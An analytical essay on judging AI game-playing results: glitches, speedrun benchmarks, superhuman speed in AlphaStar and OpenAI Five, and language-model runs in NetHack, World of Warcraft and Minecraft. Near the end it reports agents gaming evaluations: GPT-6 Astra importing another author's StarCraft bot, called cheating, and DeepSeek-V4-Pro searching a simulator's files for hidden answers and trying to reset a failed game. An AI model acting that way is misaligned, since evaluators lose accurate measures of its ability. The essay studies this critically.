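The PokéAgent Challenge was held at the same conference as the NetHack Challenge, four years later. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of its speedrunning track, in which agents played *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader. The organisers ranked entries by how many of 15 milestones they reached, then by time, then by number of actions. Of 22 teams with valid entries, six reached every milestone. The fastest agent took 40 minutes and 13 seconds, compared with 1 hour and 22 minutes for an average human and 18 minutes for the best speedrunner. The paper doesn't name the speedrun category for the 18-minute time.

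According to the PokéAgent Challenge page for the track, agents could access the game only through the official emulator interface, and a neural network had to choose the final input. Teams submitted a video, along with logs of every action for an anti-cheating check. The PokéAgent Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* also rule out "heavy heuristics", meaning too much hand-written strategy.

The PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* allow the organisers to disqualify a team for cheating but do not define cheating. A team whose agent used a glitch to pass through a wall could not have known from the rules whether its run would count. The run would have passed the log check, since a glitch uses ordinary inputs through the official interface. The team could have asked, as the rules encourage, but the organisers could also change any rule during the contest without notice, so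 they might later have banned a trick they had allowed.

The milestones probably discouraged glitches that skipped any of them. Agents were ranked first by completion and then by time, so an agent that missed a milestone would presumably have placed below slower agents that reached all 15. The ranking would not have discouraged a glitch that saved time between two milestones.

Fujinuma and colleagues note that ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses games built for the purpose. Because the games are new, agents can't look up decades of published glitches. The games' designers can also say what they intended. But purpose-built games can still have bugs. Agents found several in the hide-and-seek arena, which researchers had built themselves.

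### How SpeedrunBench works

SpeedrunBench covers nine games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Pokémon Blue* and *Civilization*. Most tasks are short, such as one level, one race track or the first gym badge. Agents play in three settings. In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses its next inputs. In the two offline settings, it edits a complete list of inputs, usually for 200 turns with one replay each. It starts either from nothing or from a "seed", a working but slow run that it has to improve.

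A seed turned out to be a handicap in *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, where it took 9,498 frames. The table shows how many frames four models needed for the first level, and lower is better.

| Model | No seed | Slow seed | Slow seed, with up to 200 test replays per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
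| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

With one replay per turn, the models made small changes to the slow run and barely improved it. When they could test up to 200 versions before submitting one, they dropped the slow route and finished four to five times faster. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best run was about two seconds, or 7%, slower than the human record. In *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after 220,000 replays, which took about 114 hours. So the number of replays can matter more than the choice of model. It probably also affects how many glitches an agent finds, since more attempts let the agent try more unusual actions.

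The models did worse in the longer games. No model improved its time in *Civilization*, and the *Pokémon* runs took about four times as long as the human reference. Averaged over all the games, the best agent took more than twice as long as the human record holders.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol started from a full tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* and made it three frames faster. The original run dates from 2003 and is about 18 seconds slower than today's best tool-assisted run, although Fujinuma and colleagues call it near-optimal. The result therefore shows that a model can slightly improve a good run, but not that it can improve on the state of the art.

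Fujinuma and colleagues seem to welcome glitches. They praise speedrunners for finding strategies that designers never anticipated. Their example of "discovery", one of the abilities they want to measure, is the 2026 code-execution glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* They note that speedrunners compete under specified conditions, "with or without glitches", but don't state which applies to the agents.

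### Which human record is the right comparison?

The missing condition matters because the human records come from different categories. For *Pokémon*, the reference is the first part of a run listed on Speedrun.com as "any% glitchless", which finished the whole game in 1:43:40. The runner reached the first badge after about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes and 14 seconds. The category's ban on glitches applied to the runner but not to the agents.

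The agents had more freedom than the human and still took four times as long, so the difference in rules can't explain why they lost. The difference would matter if an agent walked through a wall to finish in 39,000 frames, faster than the reference run. That run would not be glitchless, so the right comparison would be a human run with glitches allowed.

Another weakness of the reference is that the runner was trying to finish the whole game quickly. A good route for the whole game may include preparations before the first gym that only help later. A runner racing only to the first badge could skip these and might well beat 40,435 frames. The figure is a strong human time for that stretch, but calling it the world record for the first badge overstates it.

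In *Mario Kart 64*, by contrast, the human reference comes from a category that allows skips, and the record holder uses a shortcut that bypasses most of the track. Every model drove the full course, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well the models drive. It is a fairer test of whether they can find the fastest route, since the stated rules did not forbid the shortcut. Fujinuma and colleagues include both this game and *Pokémon* in the overall average, which therefore combines comparisons with a human who could not use glitches and one who could skip most of a race.

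They could fix this without running new tests by naming a category for each game, choosing the matching human record, and checking the agents' saved runs against the category's rules.

### Pokémon and Tuxemon

Popular games cause a further problem because models may have been trained on text about them. To test for this, Fujinuma and colleagues paired *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar open-source game with much less written about it. Ten models tried to improve a seed run to the first gym in each game, with the same number of turns.

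All ten models improved the *Pokémon* seed, but none by more than 1%. In *Tuxemon*, GLM 5.3 improved the seed by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, but four of the ten models never submitted a run that reached the gym. Different models did well in the two games, and the rank correlation between the games was −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that a result on a popular game does not predict a result on an unfamiliar one, and that this is consistent with models having seen the popular games in training. The evidence is thin. With only ten models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The *Pokémon* ranking depends on differences of less than 1%. The seeds also differed, since the one for *Pokémon* was a run by Claude Opus 5 and the one for *Tuxemon* was a scripted route.

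The finding also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier preprint, Fujinuma and colleagues reported that Kimi K3 had improved the *Pokémon* seed by 24.4%, mainly by avoiding a defeat at the gym that had greatly delayed the original run. The best improvement in *Tuxemon* was then 5.9%, so *Pokémon*, the popular game, looked easier to improve. In the October version, the larger improvements are in *Tuxemon*.

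## Does superhuman speed or precision disqualify a result?

An agent can also beat people without using a glitch. Good *StarCraft II* players try to pull damaged units out of a fight. An agent that does this for twenty units at once breaks no rule, but its opponent may still call the match unfair.

### Rate, reaction time and precision

"Superhuman speed" can mean that an agent takes more actions per minute than a person, responds sooner to unexpected events, or times planned actions more exactly. Limiting one of these abilities may have little effect on the others. An agent with a 200-millisecond reaction delay can still press a button on an exact frame if it knows in advance when that frame will come.

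Precision matters most for glitches. Suppose a trick works only if the player presses a button during one particular frame (16.7 milliseconds). The player aims for the middle of the frame, and the presses scatter around it in a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of σ milliseconds. The chance of hitting the frame is then

P = 2Φ(8.33/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a spread of 10 milliseconds, P is about 0.595. If each press is independent of the others, the chance of ten hits in a row is 0.595¹⁰, or about 0.0056.

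| Spread of the player's timing | One press | Ten presses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 90% | 37% |
| 10 milliseconds | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20 milliseconds | 32% | 0.001% |

These spreads are illustrative assumptions. A program that sends inputs straight to an emulator has no spread and succeeds every time unless the test adds randomness.

A patient person can still succeed by chance. At a 0.6% success rate, a player needs about 180 attempts on average, which takes 15 hours if each attempt lasts five minutes. A keen speedrunner might accept that. But a trick that needs 20 such presses works about once in 32,000 attempts, or once in 2,700 hours. The code-execution glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* needs 12 frames of exact button presses, so in practice it is a trick for tool-assisted speedruns.

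Borrowing rules from human players causes a problem for evaluators, because a community may never have banned a glitch that no human could perform. An agent playing under the same rules would be free to use it.

### What would a completely fair match require?

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven respects in which a match between a human and a machine can be fair or unfair:

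- Input: do both players get the same information in the same form?
- Output: can both act in the same ways, with the same limits on speed, strength and precision?
- Experience: have both spent the same amount of time playing?
- Knowledge: can both draw on the same material compiled by others, such as a book of chess openings?
- Compute: do both have the same computing power?
- Psychology: can both get tired or nervous?
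- Common sense: do both know, for example, that dragons are usually dangerous and coins worth collecting?

An AI that acts faster than humans can gain a further advantage by seeing more of the game at once. A player who sees the whole map doesn't need to use any actions to look around.

When humans play each other, organisers mostly regulate input and output, for instance through weight classes and bans on certain drugs. They treat other differences as part of a player's skill. Canaan and colleagues point out that people praise a human who knows more or calculates further ahead, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

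Input and output matter less in board games. A person placed AlphaGo's stones, and a robot arm would not have made it play better. In video games they matter a great deal and are hard to equalise. An agent can be made to play from the pixels on the screen, but it will still judge distances better than a person, while the person will recognise a spider and expect it to attack. Canaan and colleagues suggest that sticky actions prevent inhuman reactions. That seems doubtful, because at the usual setting the agent's new action still takes effect immediately three times out of four.

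Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences. This is probably right, but too strict to be of much use as a test. Two human players also differ in experience and nerves, and their matches still go ahead. Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss results from unequal matches either.

Peter Stone and colleagues proposed a more practical standard for future soccer matches between robots and people. They wanted to preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. For example, the robots should not run much faster than a person can, and should communicate only through sounds that people could hear. The essence of *StarCraft II* is harder to define, since fast hands have always been part of playing it well.

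### AlphaStar's first matches

In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They have to plan for the whole game and also control individual units in battle, which players call "micro". In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, in every game. MaNa specialised in Protoss, while TLO usually played another race.

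DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the wins that January, reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through faster clicking or reactions or its direct connection to the game. Five days later, it added a note explaining that the way TLO used his keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

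Short bursts of speed matter because a battle can decide a game in seconds. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the recordings that AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game, both on average (180 actions a minute against 270) and at its fastest over five seconds (495 against 615). But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving orders, whereas AlphaStar peaked during the battle that probably won it the game.

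Korzekwa looked at 15 matches between human professionals. Over five seconds, the players often peaked at 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, but typically at 200 to 350 in combat. After discounting wasted clicks and routine orders, he found no clear case of a person exceeding about 450 in combat. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. On six occasions it kept up more than 500 for over five seconds. Korzekwa judged this advantage large enough to have substantially affected the match.

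The figures are rough. Korzekwa, who is not an expert on the game, judged by eye when players were fighting, and his software could be off by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five. Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, found much higher rates, above 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds and above 1,500 for fractions of a second, according to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a summary on LessWrong. Part of the gap may come from how actions were counted, since the game's own counter can record a single command from AlphaStar as up to three actions.

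According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen suggested that AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of clicking needlessly and could not unlearn it, so DeepMind could not limit it to a more human speed. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a high speed limit would help AlphaStar only if it had turned the needless clicks into useful ones. Korzekwa's figures suggest that it had done so in battle.

AlphaStar could also see everything its units could see, across the whole map, while a human has to move a camera. DeepMind trained another version that used a camera, and it was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating. That is some evidence that the wider view was not decisive, but it is not evidence about clicking speed, for which DeepMind relied on averages.

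MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live match in January. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and MaNa exploited how poorly it handled its units. The earlier agents may have had the same flaw, so the loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

### AlphaStar with stricter limits

DeepMind then worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the resulting agents, which played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment.

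| | Matches in December 2018 | Live match in January 2019 | Online games, published October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, apart from hidden areas | Camera | Camera |
| Actions | 277 a minute on average, with bursts above 500 in combat | Not stated | At most 22 in five seconds |
| Delay | 350 milliseconds on average | Not stated | About 110 milliseconds, plus the wait for the next observation |
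| Races played | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| Result | Won 10 of 10 | Lost | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

The limit of 22 actions in five seconds equals 264 a minute. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, one of these actions can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target. The game's own counter could therefore register up to 792 actions a minute under the same limit, so an "actions per minute" figure means little without the counting method.

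A limit of 22 actions per five seconds also allows shorter bursts, because an agent could use most of its actions early and then wait. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals, one of the lead researchers, said that the agent's speed never spiked above what was normal for good players. In games that people believed they had played against the new version, Korzekwa found peaks of about 380 actions a minute, none of them during combat.

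The delay now had two parts. Each time the agent looked at the game, it decided when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, and its action took effect about 110 milliseconds after it looked. An event at a random moment went unseen for at least 185 milliseconds on average, so the agent's average response took roughly 300 milliseconds or more, which is no faster than a person's. But the agent could choose to look more often during a battle, when reactions matter most.

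AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Its Protoss rating was 6,275. In January DeepMind had estimated its strongest agents at around 7,000. The difference doesn't measure how much the limits weakened AlphaStar, because the earlier figure came from an internal ranking and the new agents had trained differently and played on different maps. An outside researcher told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was not yet close to the level of a world champion.

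Vinyals and colleagues also varied the action limit in a smaller experiment, with one map and one race. Lowering the limit made the agent significantly worse. Raising it also made the agent worse, perhaps because it focused on perfecting its micro and learned fewer strategies. TLO, who advised DeepMind, similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that the unlimited agents often favoured a single type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that they explored more of the game after the limits came in. So there is a reason to limit speed apart from fairness to the opponent.

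TLO said that playing the limited version felt "very fair". He is a good judge of that, but he also helped set the limits and is a co-author of the paper. MaNa, who is not a co-author, approved of the limits too. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness for such matches, and that some differences between the agent and human players remained. For example, the agent could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. The researchers add that the agent did not seem to take advantage of this.

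### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2* is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. OpenAI's system for it, OpenAI Five, chose an action every four frames, at 33 milliseconds a frame. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman on how this translates into a reaction time. An event can happen zero, one, two or three frames before the system next looks, which averages 1.5 frames, and the system can respond one frame later:

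(1.5 + 1) × 33 milliseconds = 82.5 milliseconds

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, but notes that reliable data on *Dota 2* professionals are hard to find.

Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time of its Dota 2 system to 200 milliseconds. The company saw no evidence that this changed how the system played, and attributed the system's strength to teamwork and coordination. However, it did not report win rates from before and after the change.

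Raising the delay also left the system's other advantages in place. It received the health, position and items of every visible hero at once, as numbers, as The Register (2018) described. A human has to move the camera and click on units one by one. People react in about 250 milliseconds when they are watching for a signal, but a *Dota 2* player may be looking at another part of the map. A 200-millisecond reaction would therefore be ordinary for a player who expected the event but extraordinary for one who had to notice it among everything else.

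The researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, saw that even with the longer delay, the system in the 2018 games interrupted spells and combined its heroes' powers in ways that looked impossible for people. A Motherboard article called the advantages "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments had disqualified humans for using mice that play back programmed actions.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals later that month, then beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. In a blog post on that match, Irpan (2019) wrote that the system's reaction times looked more believable. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games, counting every game the human team abandoned as a win. One human team beat it ten times in a row, which would be surprising if it had been winning on reflexes alone.

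### What delay did to the *Smash Bros.* agents

Researchers can measure how much an agent depends on quick reactions by slowing it down. A 2017 agent by Vlad Firoiu and colleagues beat professional players of the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* while reacting within about two frames, or 33 milliseconds. In *At Human Speed* (2018), they held an agent to a human reaction time and found that the performance of standard learning methods quickly dropped.

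Delay makes the game harder because the agent has to act on old information. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames, it chooses each move from what it saw 12 frames earlier, and its opponent may have jumped or started an attack since then. Firoiu and colleagues added a neural network that predicts the current state of the game from the delayed one, and with it the agent could again compete with professionals.

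The drop suggests that much of the earlier agent's strength came from its reflexes. The recovery is more interesting because the slower agent could no longer wait to see what its opponent did and had to anticipate it, as human players do. But the delay did not make its button presses less exact, so even this agent did not play entirely within human limits.

### *Portal* with the clock stopped

Current language models often have the opposite problem of thinking too slowly to play in real time. In September 2026, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game stayed paused while the model thought. The model received screenshots and its character's position, and sent back a sequence of inputs. A modified version of SourcePauseTool then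 unpaused the game and carried out the inputs.

GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. An edited video without the pauses lasts about two hours, so the game was paused for about 22 hours, or roughly 24 seconds per call on average. The model had no walkthrough or scripted help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own*.

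Finishing *Portal* this way is good evidence that the model can find its way around a three-dimensional space and solve puzzles. Most of the game's difficulty is in working out what to do, and in most rooms a human player can also stand still and think for as long as they like. But the run can't show that the model could play the game in real time. The pauses help most when the character is in mid-air or under fire, when a human has to act quickly. CozyBlaze did not present the run as a benchmark.

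Pausing the game while an agent chooses a move can therefore give it the same kind of advantage as fast reactions. A model that needs 24 seconds to choose a move is very slow in real time but responds instantly in game time. An evaluator who reports only the two hours of game time would make the model look much faster than it is.

### How players judge superhuman opponents

Soon after the AlphaStar matches, Korzekwa surveyed friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group, and got 20 usable responses. Overall, respondents thought the matches had been unfair to the humans. They rated AlphaStar's peak speed and its camera control as the most important of 12 possible factors in its win over MaNa. Some did not think AlphaStar was as good as the best humans, even though it had just won ten out of ten games against professionals.

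Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, tested whether it helps to tell players about an AI opponent's superhuman abilities. They had 32 people play *StarCraft II* against a strong agent and told some of them about these abilities. They also ran the experiment with simulated players, each built from a profile of skills and attitudes.

Openness could reduce suspicion, but it also made some novices resentful or led them to rely too much on the agent playing flawlessly. Experienced players tended to decide that it was unbeatable and give up on winning, and some tried only to make the game last longer. This can inflate an agent's win rate, because people who have given up are easier to beat. The evidence is thin, though, because the 32 participants were split between groups and much of the data came from simulated players, who may not react as real ones do.

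Chua and colleagues count an agent as fair if it stays within typical physical limits, uses no information hidden from its opponent, and avoids tactics that the community rejects. The December version of AlphaStar fails the first condition. Its whole-map view is harder to classify, because a human could have seen the same things, but not all at once.

### The case for disqualifying fast agents

People who want to disqualify these results argue that the agent won through speed and precision when the match was supposed to test its judgement. An agent that can save every damaged unit in a battle can win with a plan that would lose for anyone else, so the win doesn't show that the plan was good.

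In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the system's developers, adds that changing how players interact with a game changes the game. Chess without a time limit depends much more on brute-force search, while chess with a one-microsecond limit mainly tests how efficiently the program is written. Vinyals and colleagues similarly point out that Blizzard designed *StarCraft II* for people with limited speed, and that some strategies stop working without those limits. On this view, the December agents were playing a game close to *StarCraft II* but different from the one professionals play.

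However, these arguments count only against a particular interpretation of the score. AlphaStar did win ten games, under conditions its opponents had agreed to.

### The case for counting speed

Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar's style of play. As Canaan and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers built AlphaStar to develop methods for complex problems outside games, so it is good that it found a strategy that fully uses its advantages. Canaan and colleagues agree that acting often and taking in a lot of information at once may be unfair in a game but extremely desirable elsewhere.

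Speed is also part of *StarCraft II*. Professionals practise for years to get faster, and nobody disqualifies them for being faster than their opponents. Fast control requires judgment, since the player has to decide which of forty units to move and where. It would be odd to credit an agent for choosing a good building but not for choosing a good target.

Korzekwa answers that people already knew computers were fast, and he was more interested in whether they could make better decisions. This seems right but incomplete. Speed is useful if an agent will one day control machinery that requires quick reactions, but nobody needs a match against MaNa to learn that the agent is fast. A match without speed limits is more informative when the agent loses than when it wins, because a loss shows that even superhuman speed could not make up for its bad decisions.

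### Limits only for claims about human-like skill

A middle position is that a superhuman agent's result should stand, and that the agent needs human limits only if someone wants to use the result as evidence of human-like skill. The December matches are evidence that AlphaStar could beat two professionals under the stated conditions, but they don't support DeepMind's claim that it won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. The later games are better evidence for that kind of claim, although they put AlphaStar below the very best players.

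This seems the most sensible of the three views, but someone still has to choose the limits, and those based on the average human, the average professional and the fastest professional would all differ. Korzekwa suggests a cautious limit of 215 actions a minute, the lowest combat peak of any winner in the professional matches he studied. A person has won at that speed, so an agent held to it can't win by being faster than a human needs to be. It could still win through perfect aim, so precision would need a limit too, for instance by adding a small random error to where and when the agent clicks.

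Researchers could also test the same agent at several reaction speeds and publish all the results, instead of choosing one speed. If its win rate barely changes between 80 and 250 milliseconds of delay, its reflexes were not the reason it won. If the win rate falls sharply, readers can see roughly how much of it depended on speed. OpenAI could have published such a comparison when it slowed down OpenAI Five.

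## Is a result valid when a language model knows the tricks or reads the game's files?

The agent that found the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* started with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model may have been trained on walkthroughs, speedrunning forums and lists of glitches. It can also write programs to help it play. If its harness includes a command line, it may be able to open files that someone playing on screen never sees.

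A win is harder to interpret when the model may already know the exploit or can read the game's files. A model that walks through a wall may have discovered the gap, remembered it from a forum or read about it in the game's code, and a video of the run would look the same in each case.

### Two runs by GPT-6 Astra

No agent finished *NetHack* in the 2021 contest. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished the game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt. It played a dwarven Valkyrie on Hardfought, a public server where people also play, and took 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had written about building a harness by hand and watching several models struggle with the game. This time the model built the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the harness's code.

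The other run took place in *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players complete quests and fight monsters. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* reports that GPT-6 Astra, working from a single prompt, completed every quest in the Valley of Trials, where orc characters begin, in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server running AzerothCore, an open-source server program, and connected through a client called agent-wow. The client has no code for walking or fighting, so the model had to write its own.

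| | *NetHack* | *World of Warcraft* |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | The game's text screen, with some added structure | 28 types of message from the server, and no images |
| What it could look up | The game's source code | The server's quest database and its maps of walkable ground |
| How it acted | Key presses, sometimes several at once, with helper programs for tedious jobs | Messages to the server, sent by its own programs |
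| Result | Won on the third attempt | Cleared the first zone in 40 minutes |

### Which claims about the *NetHack* run hold up?

The win is well documented because Hardfought kept its own record of the game. Hand-written bots had won before, but Kenny says this was the first win by a language-model agent "as far as I can determine".

An agent's access to NetHack's source code is less unfair than it may sound, because human players can read it too. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, call reading the code to work out how to win "practically a rite of passage" for devoted players. The code contains the game's rules, such as what each monster can do, but not the layout of a particular dungeon, which the game generates from random numbers. The agent played on somebody else's server, so it had to explore the dungeon like any other player.

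An earlier bot did predict *NetHack*'s random numbers, using a cluster of rented computers, pellsson reports in *SWAGGINZZZ*, which shares the bot's name. In 2019 it won after 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds, the first six minutes of which a human friend spent looking for a fountain. pellsson expected some people to call this cheating, and joked that the friend was the only help the bot had. Ryan and colleagues report that a patch soon stopped the trick from working. Knowing the random numbers in advance is a much bigger advantage than knowing the rules. GPT-6 Astra needed almost 18 times as many turns, which looks more like ordinary careful play.

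GPT-6 Astra won one game in three, with one of the strongest characters, so the run doesn't show that it can win reliably. Ryan and colleagues call the wins by bots and AI agents "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that relied on lucky dungeons and easy characters. They have a product to promote, since they work for the software-testing company Antithesis, whose system finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. But that system searches for a winning path through a given dungeon, which is more like a tool-assisted speedrun than one game on a public server.

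### Which claims about the *World of Warcraft* run hold up?

The time and the lack of deaths come from the developer's account and a video. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but they cover only the first zone of a very large game. The claim that the agent planned well is also still justified, because the agent did the quests in a sensible order, sold junk, bought training before the last cave, and picked up both of the cave's quests so it could do them in one trip.

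Calling the agent "blind" is misleading. It saw no pictures, but it received the game's state as data, so it did not have to interpret a screen. In *Portal*, the same model had to work from screenshots and its character's position.

The developer compared the agent's use of the quest database to a person spending hours on Wowhead, a fan site that lists quests. The comparison is partly right, since a person could learn most of the same facts there. But Tom's Hardware points out that the agent read the data the server runs on, whereas a fan site can be wrong.

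The developer also called the agent's route-finding "optimal", but an existing route-finding library, Detour, found the routes. The agent wrote a small program that passed the server's own maps of walkable ground to Detour. This is good evidence that the model can connect pieces of software, but very little evidence that it can navigate a landscape.

Some of those routes used map bugs, apparently places where the terrain lacked the solid surfaces it should have had. It is unclear whether this counts as an ordinary glitch. If a person using the normal client could walk the same way, the agent used a bug in the game. Otherwise, it got through only because it had written its own rules for walking. The bug may also come from AzerothCore rather than the original game, much as the reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* may have come from the emulator.

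### Is remembering a glitch a skill?

If a model performs a wall jump in its first minute of *Super Mario Bros.*, it has probably read about the trick. Researchers call a test contaminated when its answers appeared in a model's training data, because the score may then reflect memory. A glitch guide isn't quite an answer key, though, because the model still has to press the button at the right moment.

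Whether a model's memory of known tricks counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested. It doesn't weaken a claim that the model can finish a game quickly, since speedrunners' records also count when they use tricks that others found. But it undermines a claim that the model can discover strategies. For example, a model could repeat the published recipe for the 2026 code-execution glitch without doing any of the search that made finding it an achievement.

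Knowing about a game is often not enough to play it well. Kenny likes *NetHack* as a test partly because a model can explain correctly how to handle a monster and then fail to do it. The models that struggled in January had presumably been trained on much the same guides.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an October 2026 run in which four agents entered a new world with instructions to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths. Crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon, as any guide to the fight explains, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knew a great deal about *Minecraft* from its training. Yet about 21 hours passed before one agent pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon's health. By then the team had been able to reach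 the dragon for more than seven hours.

Tests on unfamiliar games can help separate recall from discovery. SpeedrunBench paired *Pokémon* with the obscure *Tuxemon* for this purpose, but the differences in results were too small to settle much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the benchmark's purpose-built games. This suggests that the model's wins in famous games don't all come from memory.

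That still doesn't show where a particular glitch came from, but the log of the run may help. An agent that performs a ten-step trick correctly on its first try probably remembered it, while one that bumps into a wall, notices something odd and tries again has discovered at least part of the trick itself.

Downloading someone else's player differs from reading their advice, because a person who reads a guide still has to play. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) describes a *StarCraft* contest in which each model had an hour to write its own bot. GPT-6 Astra brought in Stardust, a strong bot that Bruce Nielsen had written in 2020. The organiser called the code contaminated, restored an earlier version and let the model continue. Two days later, it had lost 1,000 games and won none. Any games it had won with Stardust would have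 been evidence of Nielsen's skill.

### Where does the game end?

A workable rule is to count what an agent achieves through the game's controls, but not what it achieves by altering or taking information from the software around the game. Speedrunners accept SethBling's memory-corrupting run of *Super Mario World* because he made every change through the controller. A harness that wrote the same values directly into memory would bring up the same closing credits without playing the game.

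Reading a game's memory is harder to classify than writing to it. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a harness that reads the game's memory and lists the legal options for a model called Jev to choose from. The harness never writes to memory, so it can't alter the game. But reading memory can reveal information the game hides from players, so an evaluator has to specify which information the agent may have.

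Human communities sometimes tolerate a run that goes beyond legitimate play. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes using a model to find a software flaw in *NetHack* and topping a public leaderboard. The maintainers fixed the flaw but let the score stand.

Faldor and colleagues decided in advance which methods their *Minecraft* agents could use. The agents could do anything within the rules of the game's survival mode, but the researchers instructed them to pursue the goal without exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation. A fifth agent watched for violations and found none, nor did the researchers find any in a sample of the logs. The fifth agent ran on the same model as the players, so it might have judged the same actions acceptable. The researchers also kept all 2,783 programs that the players ran before the win, and none used a server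 command.

These rules still leave a borderline case. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of each other so that the game would unload the empty area and reset the dragon. People also use the jump as a quick way home. It seems fairer to say the players worked around a flaw than exploited one, since a stuck dragon is itself a fault, though a strict reader could call it an exploit.

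### How *CausalGame* handled agents that looked for the answers

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to treat agents that clearly went outside the game. The agents design drones and try to work out why some survive their missions. They can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 more. The evidence is deliberately misleading. In one scenario, a working antenna attracts enemies, so most survivors have broken antennas, and an agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes things worse.

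When given a command line, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often searched the simulator's software for the hidden settings instead of testing drones. In some sessions it tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. Chen and colleagues counted these runs as failures and left them out of the survival averages. The searching had usually used up the agent's steps before it submitted a valid design, so there was often no score to include.

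Leaving a run out penalizes a model less than giving it a zero. If a model looks for the answers in half its runs and plays well in the rest, its average will still look good. Readers also need to know how many runs the evaluators removed.

The evaluators also gave away part of the puzzle by mistake, because the simulator's normal replies contained the name of the hidden scenario. Thirteen models repeated the name in their final reports, in 20% to 62% of trials. On those trials, drone survival averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than it did after Chen and colleagues removed the name. For GLM-5.1, it was 94% with the name and 66% without. Knowing the name probably can't explain that whole difference, because Chen and colleagues calculate that even a perfect design would reach only 78–85%.

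The scores were poor evidence of causal reasoning, even though an agent hardly interferes with anything by reading a label in a normal reply, and the main results come from the repaired version.

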